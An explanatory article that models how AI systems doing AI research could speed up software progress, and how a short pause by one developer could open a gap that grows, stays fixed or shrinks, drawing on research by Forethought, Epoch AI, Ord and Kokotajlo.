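# How software feedback loops could magnify short delays in AI development

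## Why might a few weeks of delay matter so much?

AI companies increasingly use their AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. Many researchers expect this to speed up progress, and some conclude that a developer who stops for a few weeks at the wrong moment could fall permanently behind its competitors. Others think the speed-up will fade, or that trailing companies will copy the leaders. The dispute gained practical importance in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal limits on how quickly companies may put new AI systems to work on building better ones.

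### How AI models improve

Developers build an AI model from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power available for training models, running them and doing experiments. Training adjusts the internal settings of a large network until it performs well on huge quantities of data, and algorithms are the methods for doing this.

A developer can get a better model by using more compute and data, or by improving the software. OpenAI's GPT-3 is an example of the first approach, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the structure of the network, the training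 procedure, ways of obtaining good data, and the extra programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser.

Software efficiency is how much AI capability or AI labour a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by tracking how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Forethought reports an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. After weighing this against the faster fall in the cost of running models, Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running.

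In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei explains the same idea using what he calls a "compute multiplier". An innovation with a multiplier of two lets a company get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. Companies typically still spend as much as before, or more, and train a smarter model.

Making a model more efficient to run also increases research capacity when the model does research. If it needs half as much computing to do an hour's work, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it.

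### The software feedback loop

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reduces this process to a chain of AI systems in which each system creates a successor that is better at AI research.

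AI could feed back into its own development through software, chip design or chip manufacturing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates these loops by how long each takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. Fitting new technology into chip factories and producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The software feedback loop could therefore move fastest. In this loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code used to build AI, and the better AI then improves them further. A software intelligence explosion would be a large acceleration of AI progress from software improvements alone.

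The loop speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement takes. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run 1,000 AI researchers. After six months, these researchers find enough improvements to double software efficiency, and the company replaces them all with the new version. The same chips now run 2,000 researchers of the same quality. If each further doubling takes the same amount of work as the first, the next arrives in three months and the one after that in six weeks. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes six months and progress holds steady. If each takes three times as much, the next doubling takes nine months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

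Older technologies also had feedback loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI may differ in how much of the work machines take over. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer could use its compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

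Part of this has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* adds that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although the amount of code is a weak indicator of how much faster the models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Chan and colleagues, more cautiously, judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence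 explosion, but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

### The argument that a short delay is costly

The case for worrying about a few weeks runs as follows.

1. When AI systems do most AI research, each improvement gives the developer a larger or more capable research workforce, and progress accelerates.
2. A competitor who keeps going therefore gains more in each week than it gained in the week before.
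3. A developer who stops for a few weeks resumes where it left off, while the competitor has moved on and is now moving faster. The delayed developer falls further behind in capability, even if it later passes through every stage at the same speed as the competitor did.
4. Past some size, the gap allows the leader to stay ahead whatever the follower does.

A few weeks of delay could matter a lot if AI progress accelerates greatly. Chan and colleagues point out that at ten times the present pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. A developer who stopped for six weeks at that point would miss more than a year of progress at today's pace.

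Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that every month of lead would matter, and that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In January 2025, Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China partly because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, which might turn a temporary American lead into a durable one. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also describes the first nation to automate AI research as gaining an expanding lead, and warns that rivals might threaten sabotage rather than accept this. Ord argues more narrowly that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind,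 making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Opponents of slowing down use this reasoning to argue against treaties and regulation. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. He also warns that if China stole an automated researcher and accepted less caution and less "unreasonable regulation and delay", it could get through the intelligence explosion faster than the United States. Amodei favours limits but shares part of this concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a stop or pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

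The strength of the objection depends on the kind of delay. Anthropic's postponed training run is a single interruption, after which development goes on as before. Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a company to wait after finishing each new model before using it to improve later ones, while research continued with older models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait recurs in every turn of the loop, so its effect can add up, unlike that of a single stop of the same length.

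The effect of a delay also depends on which competitors have to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks could use up much of a lead over an American competitor but a much smaller part of the lead over a Chinese one. A law that bound every American company would change their relative positions less, and the objection to delay would then rest mainly on developers abroad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's reply that the United States has other means of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

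People who accept that gaps widen still disagree about what to do. Ord counts the widening among the reasons against pursuing self-improvement at all, and lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that its holder can use some of it, for instance to delay six months for safety work in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for that. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), objects that a top laboratory increases the imbalance of power when it uses its best model for frontier research. He would open self-improvement to everyone, and thinks a company that calls for slowing down while holding the best model should bar itself from using it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed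 by an international deal. If a deal proved impossible and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so even under his plan the size of the lead would limit how much development could slow.

### The counterargument

The first reply is that ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easier discoveries early. Chan and colleagues note that chip hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. Forethought explains that if these effects are strong enough, automation brings an initial jump in the speed of progress, which then slows again. The leader would gain proportionally less each week, and a follower a few weeks behind would draw closer in capability.

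Compute also limits progress, because a company cannot quickly obtain many more chips. Even a million AI researchers would need machines to test their ideas, and long training runs take time however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. They think the limited data on diminishing returns favour acceleration.

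Compute also weakens the argument because a developer that pauses keeps its chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage over China in AI compute, which is about ninefold, matters more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since research does not divide neatly among more machines. On that estimate, the American laboratory could give up part of its lead and later win it back.

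Finally, competitors can copy a leader's progress through publications, staff who change employers, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can acquire most of that progress overnight by such means. Aschenbrenner, though he stresses that months matter, largely agrees about the danger. He thinks someone could convey the essential algorithmic recipe in a one-hour call, and he expects China to steal it unless the laboratories tighten their security. But companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a laboratory that guarded its secrets well could complete several cycles of a fast feedback loop before outsiders had anything to copy.

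### Lateness, gap and dominance

Claims that a delay would be damaging often merge three questions: how late the developer is, how large the resulting gap in capabilities is, and whether that gap is decisive.

The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment. The same clock-time lead can go with very different capability gaps, depending on how fast software improves. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a developer six weeks behind has about 15 percent less of it than the leader. If it doubles every six weeks, that developer has half as much as the leader.

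Whether a gap gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to, depends on much besides the models. In his sentence about "mere months", Aschenbrenner goes from lateness to capability to military dominance, and a reader could accept the first two and doubt the third. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises this doubt against Amodei. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in some areas, such as cyberspace, but that capability gains in areas that favour defence could even improve stability.

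## How does a fixed delay turn into a growing gap?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all others if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. In his model, projects discover innovations and choose whether to publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use all public innovations and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets discovers new innovations slightly faster, so its lead over the second-best project grows. Kokotajlo added that the lead would grow faster still if projects discovered innovations faster the more they held, as they would in an intelligence explosion. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

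Kokotajlo later added a note that he had "made a big mistake" in the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, he explains that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that set off three seconds apart and accelerate onto a motorway. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the first car is still three seconds ahead when both are on the motorway.

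Suppose both cars accelerate at 3 metres per second every second. When the second car sets off, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Seven seconds later the gap is 76.5 metres. If each car holds its speed once it reaches 30 metres per second, the gap settles at 90 metres. If they later reach a queue and slow to 5 metres per second, it shrinks to 15 metres. The second car always passes each point on the road three seconds after the first.

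A developer that stops for six weeks and then carries on as before will reach each later level of capability six weeks after its competitor, if the two are otherwise identical and share nothing. The capability gap at any moment is therefore whatever the leader gained in the previous six weeks. This gap widens if progress accelerates, stays the same if progress is steady, and narrows if progress slows, even though the lead in time remains six weeks.

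### Choosing a scale

Whether a gap grows can also depend on how one measures it. In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it already has. Suppose each project's ideas double every year, and the leader starts with 200 while the follower starts with 100. A year later they have 400 and 200. The difference has doubled, but the leader still has twice as many ideas as the follower and is still one year ahead.

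In Ord's chess example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength rose exponentially over the same years. Ord says there is no agreement on which scale is natural for AI capability in general.

The clock-time lead avoids this problem because the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level is the same on any two scales that rank AI systems in the same order. For the capability gap, a ratio of software efficiencies has a practical meaning because it is also the ratio of the AI workforces that the two developers could run on equal chips.

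A gap in time can also be measured in two ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leading and a following country, and separates the calendar lag from the catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still remain ahead. For identical developers with fixed compute and no shared knowledge, both equal the original delay. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. It would take longer because most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less of it to gain as the follower catches up.

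In Gan's example, a lag of a few months also becomes a much larger capability gap as the leader accelerates. His capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this range in 18 months, but needs about 15 of them for the first half. At the start, a six-month lag puts the follower only about 0.06 below the leader. A developer following the leader's path three months behind would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top. Gan chose this scenario for illustration, and part of the acceleration in it comes from growth in compute.

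One reader of Kokotajlo's correction asked whether power comes from the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He had assumed that dominance depended on the lead in time, but that less time was needed as progress sped up.

### The research equation

To find out how the gap changes, one needs to know whether progress accelerates. Ord and Chan and colleagues both use an equation from the economics of innovation:

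dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating.

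The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work as the one before, so the work doubles each time if β is 1 and stays the same if β is 0.

When AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, then

L = C × A

Putting this into the research equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, meaning its increase as a proportion of its current level:

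growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only the last part changes. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows if β is larger.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. To keep efficiency (A) growing at a steady rate, labour (L) has to rise fast enough for L^λ to keep up with A^β. Each doubling of labour is therefore enough to sustain r doublings of efficiency. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour. If r is above 1, this is more labour than steady growth requires, so the next doubling comes sooner.

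In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 AI researchers, progress held steady when each doubling took twice as much work as the last, so β and r were both 1. When each doubling took three times as much work as the last, β was about 1.58 and r was about 0.63.

Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, as do all the calculations below. Ord uses r for the whole exponent of A once AI does the research, which is 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the point between acceleration and slowdown, but with λ at 1 and β at two thirds, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is about 1.33.

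In this equation, compute and researcher productivity affect how fast progress is but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a small change in capability grows if the gain from the feedback loop is larger than the loss from harder problems. In that model, more compute, money or effort can speed up progress without moving it across this threshold. Progress can therefore be rapid before it crosses the threshold or slow afterwards, so a developer considering a delay cannot tell from the current speed of AI progress whether the resulting gap would widen.

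The equation fits savings in running AI better than savings in training it. More efficient training gives a company more capable AI researchers rather than more of them, so the equation applies only if doubling training efficiency is assumed to be worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord says the equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

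### From a delay to a gap

When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency, and the solution of the equation climbs to infinity at a definite date, the vertical asymptote. Nobody needs to believe that this will happen in order to use the earlier part of the curve. If T is the time left before the asymptote, efficiency is proportional to

1 / T^(1/(λ−β))

One can work out T from the present pace, since it equals 1 divided by (λ−β) times the growth rate.

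A developer that has lost a time τ (the Greek letter tau) follows the same curve, but reaches each point τ later. When the leader has T left, the follower has T + τ. Dividing the leader's efficiency by the follower's gives the capability gap:

gap = (1 + τ/T)^(1/(λ−β))

While T is much longer than the delay τ, the gap stays close to 1, so the developers are nearly level. The gap grows as T shrinks, even though τ stays the same.

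When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate g, and the gap stays at e^(g×τ), where e is about 2.718.

When r is below 1, the curve has no asymptote ahead of it. Efficiency keeps rising, but at a falling growth rate. Let S be 1 divided by (β−λ) times the leader's current growth rate. S increases by one month every month, and the gap is

gap = (S / (S−τ))^(1/(β−λ))

As S grows large compared with the delay, the gap shrinks towards 1. The follower never fully catches up, because it is always six weeks behind, but six weeks of progress matters less and less.

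The same reasoning applies to national economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays at eight. If each country's growth rate rises with its own output, the ratio grows, and the larger economy eventually accounts for almost all of the combined output. The countries differ in size rather than starting date, but the size gap is equivalent to a delay because the smaller country is at a point on the growth curve that the larger one has already passed. The result depends on the countries not trading or copying each other's technology, and Forethought finds the objection about copying fairly convincing.

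### A six-week delay in numbers

Suppose two developers start level, with equal, fixed amounts of compute. AI does all their research, and their software efficiency is growing sixfold a year. One then pauses all research for six weeks. The table shows what happens for three values of r when λ is 1. The leader's pace is its growth rate relative to its starting rate, and the gap is the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's.

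| Returns to research effort (r) | Time since the delay began | Leader's pace | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Six weeks | 1.07 times | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | One year | 2.5 times | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | About 1.5 years | 10 times | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | About 19 months, with six weeks left before the asymptote | 15 times | 8 |
| 1 | Any time from six weeks on | Unchanged | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | Six weeks | 0.94 times | 1.22 |
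| 0.75 | One year | 0.63 times | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | Five years | 0.25 times | 1.05 |

The starting rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. It bases this estimate on a single numerical scale for models and benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models evaluated on different tests.

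The figure of 4.8 assumes that λ is 1 and r is 1.5, which makes β two thirds and λ−β one third. Sixfold annual growth is a continuous growth rate of about 1.79 a year, so the asymptote is 3/1.79, or about 1.67, years away. When progress is ten times as fast, a tenth of that time is left, or about 8.7 weeks. A six-week delay then produces a gap of (1 + 6/8.7)^3, or 4.8. With equal numbers of chips, the follower could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers as the leader.

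When the delayed developer resumes work, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Even with r at 1.5, the gap takes nearly 15 months to reach 2, but it then rises to 8 in less than four months. A company could see little damage from a competitor's short pause for a year and still learn almost nothing about what would happen next.

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the inputs. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, λ−β is only one sixth, so progress accelerates more gently and takes about three years to become ten times as fast. But the gap at that point is larger, at 5.9, because with gentler acceleration the leader was already close to its current pace six weeks earlier and gained more during those weeks. At ten times the starting pace, a six-week delay can't produce a gap of more than about 8 for any value of r above 1.

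For progress to become ten times as fast, software efficiency must rise 1,000-fold in the version with λ at 1 and a millionfold in the version with λ at 0.5. The second version produces the larger gap, but only if software has far more room to improve.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast and efficiency has risen about 370-fold. They do not calculate the effect of a delay, but the formula gives a roughly fourfold gap in efficiency at that point for a developer six weeks behind.

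The gap also depends on the starting rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of efficiency progress and puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a six-week delay produces a constant gap of 1.11 if r is 1. If r is 1.5 and λ is 1, progress takes almost three years to become ten times as fast as it was at the start, and the gap at that point is 2.5 instead of 4.8.

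The table could also understate the gap, because it assumes that progress continues at today's pace when AI takes over the research and accelerates only from there. If full automation immediately tripled the pace, the constant gap for r = 1 would be about 1.86 rather than 1.23.

### What happens when the assumptions change

With fixed compute, the eventual gap does not depend on when the interruption happens. A developer that stops for six weeks at the beginning and one that does so a year later both end up six weeks behind on the same curve. The later stop opens a larger gap immediately, but by then the gap from the earlier stop has grown to the same size. This weakens the claim that a short delay is especially harmful late in an intelligence explosion, at least for developers who would otherwise be identical.

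Growing compute changes this result. In Gan's model, chips continue to accumulate while a developer pauses, so the developer goes through each later stage with more compute than the leader had at that stage. If both developers' compute doubles after the delay and λ is 1, the follower can do the research it missed in half the time, and a six-week lead shrinks to three weeks. If λ is 0.5, the lead shrinks to a little over four weeks. With growing compute, a late stop does set a developer back more than an early one, because it leaves more computing power unused.

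Gan's calculations show the effect when two countries agree to freeze their capabilities but their compute keeps growing. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of the freeze it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The capability gap stays constant while the time needed to close it shrinks, which is the reverse of what happens to Kokotajlo's cars.

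The table also assumes that the delayed developer does no research for six weeks. If it continued at half its normal rate, it would lose the equivalent of three weeks. So a company that postpones one large training run while its researchers keep working may fall behind by much less than the length of the postponement, depending on how much of their work needs the new model.

The growing gap depends just as much on the two developers sharing nothing. Kokotajlo also argues in the correction that when most progress comes from ideas available to everyone, the lead in clock time shrinks as progress speeds up.

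Finally, the equation must stop holding before the asymptote. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table. With r at 1.5, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast, and about every ten days when six weeks remain before the asymptote. Developers would have to put improvements to use much faster than three-month training runs allow. This makes the gap of 8 the least reliable number in the table.

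Ord thinks the improvement cycle will probably reach some minimum length. Progress might then settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and later level off as software approached a limit. The gap between the leader and a developer six weeks behind would widen during the acceleration, stay constant during the steady growth and close as the leader slowed down. If both developers had the same limit, the follower would get close to it six weeks after the leader did. Chan and colleagues also expect r to drop below 1 eventually, though they do not know how much progress would come first.

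## Will software progress accelerate or run into diminishing returns?

Once AI does all the research, the capability gap left by a delay grows if r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1. No AI company has yet done its research without humans, so economists and forecasters estimate r from the years when people did the research.

### Estimating r from past research

Suppose that software efficiency in some field has grown at a steady rate while the research workforce also grew. In the research equation, λ times the growth rate of labour then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

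r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

If efficiency doubles every nine months and the workforce doubles every year, r is about 1.33.

In March 2025, Forethought used estimates of this kind to argue that r is probably above 1. It relied mainly on Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which gave a central estimate of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for four neighbouring fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Forethought gave these fields less weight because they have less in common with leading AI models.

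*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimate was 1.26 for computer vision (90 percent range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The range for reinforcement learning was the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

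A different measure of effort gives a lower estimate of r, even for language models. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of research spending. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period, which puts r at about 0.96. They add that all their estimates would fall by two thirds, to below 1, if AI labour grew while the compute for experiments stayed fixed and each could only partly replace the other.

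### What can bias the estimate

Counting papers in one field misses the work that the field borrows from others. The Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff misses the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academia's workforce and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have. Including academia would therefore lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

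Growth in compute probably biases estimates of r upwards. Efficiency improved while developers were also training much larger models, and some of the improvements may have worked only because the models were larger. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which would raise r. Most of the data also cover efficiency in training models rather than in running them.

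The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. Chan and colleagues' average of 1.40 for λ means doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. The value of λ strongly affects how quickly progress accelerates. If r is 1.4 but λ is only 0.3, progress takes almost six years to become ten times as fast instead of 17 months, and efficiency has to rise several hundred billion-fold in that time.

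Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of the same records. For example, a company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. They concede that the most useful tests might need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

### Simulating full automation

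In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based a simulation on the image recognition estimate. They first adjusted r for differences between past research and research by AI. The table shows how they got from 1.4 to their central value of 1.2.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | None | 1.4 |
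| More efficient training produces smarter AI researchers, which are worth more than extra copies | Multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools also improve the models | Multiply by 1.45 | About 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Subtract 1 | About 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | Multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Human researchers will have made many of the easier improvements by 2030 | Subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

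Each of these adjustments is larger than the margin by which the final figure exceeds 1. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged would lower r to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses to check safety or understand the results.

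1. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a central value of 8.
2. After each doubling of efficiency, the time to the next is the previous time multiplied by 2^(p×(1/r−1)). Here p plays the part of λ, reduced to allow for the role of compute in research. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a central value of 0.3.
3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount that brings it to zero when software reaches its ceiling.

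The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought ran the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. More than three years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60 percent of the runs, and more than ten years did in about 20 percent. A year of progress here means the combined progress from compute and software in a recent year. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

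Forethought based its estimate of the initial jump partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of the total gain implied that software progress would become 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates of each source of the gain implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower central value, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

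The initial jump in speed may matter more than r in determining how far a delay sets a developer back. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. An eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, so nearly all the acceleration comes at the start. A second developer that reached full automation six weeks after the first would be almost four doublings behind, and the leader would have about 14 times as much AI research labour on equal chips.

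The delay would still matter if r were below 1. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. A six-week delay at the start would then open a roughly 2.5-fold gap in efficiency, which would shrink to about 1.3-fold after ten months.

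### The ceiling on software

There must be some limit to what better software can get from a given amount of compute, since no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as an expert. Forethought estimates that this limit is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI able to automate the research. Even the lower figure means a millionfold improvement.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. Learning over a human lifetime takes roughly 10^24 computing operations, while Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. Training could therefore improve by about four orders of magnitude before AI matched human efficiency, and Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six.

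Forethought then estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. People live too briefly to learn from as much data as a brain of their size could use, and an AI researcher would not have to spend its training on subjects unrelated to its work. The brain is also limited by slow signals and purely local changes to its connections. Forethought assigns a factor to each limitation, for example between 3 and 100 for the physical constraints on the brain. Multiplying the factors gives a gap of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some gains may be counted more than once.

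These factors are largely guesses, and Forethought acknowledges they are the weakest part of the model. It also points out that the total would far exceed any improvement on record. In the largest it cites, training a model equal to GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient in three years.

The ceiling affects the outcome long before software reaches it. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range, that would happen after a little under two orders of magnitude. Forethought notes that r could instead fall much sooner, if further gains needed enormous experiments, or stay high until software was close to its limit.

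In response to the charge of guesswork, the paper defends its broad result but not its precise figures, and describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It estimates that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. Progress thirty times as fast would require either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new kind of AI.

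Forethought also tried two more realistic versions of the model. One accounts for the time needed to train each new system, which barely changes the results. The other has AI take over research gradually, which raises the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year from under 20 percent to 32 percent. Both rely on similar guesses about the ceiling, so they test the model's structure more than its inputs.

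### Better data and larger training runs

Estimates of r also depend on how fast software has been improving, which is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates with error ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. For the same growth in research effort, tenfold annual progress would imply an r about twice as high as threefold progress would.

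Ho doubts that new algorithms explain all of this. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold over that period, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that.

Better data is one likely explanation. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on selecting data, producing it with other models and building practice tasks. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another model's outputs, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. If most progress came from data, AI systems that were good at inventing algorithms might speed up progress less than past trends suggest. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI can improve data too, by checking and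 filtering it, writing more varied problems and helping to build practice environments.

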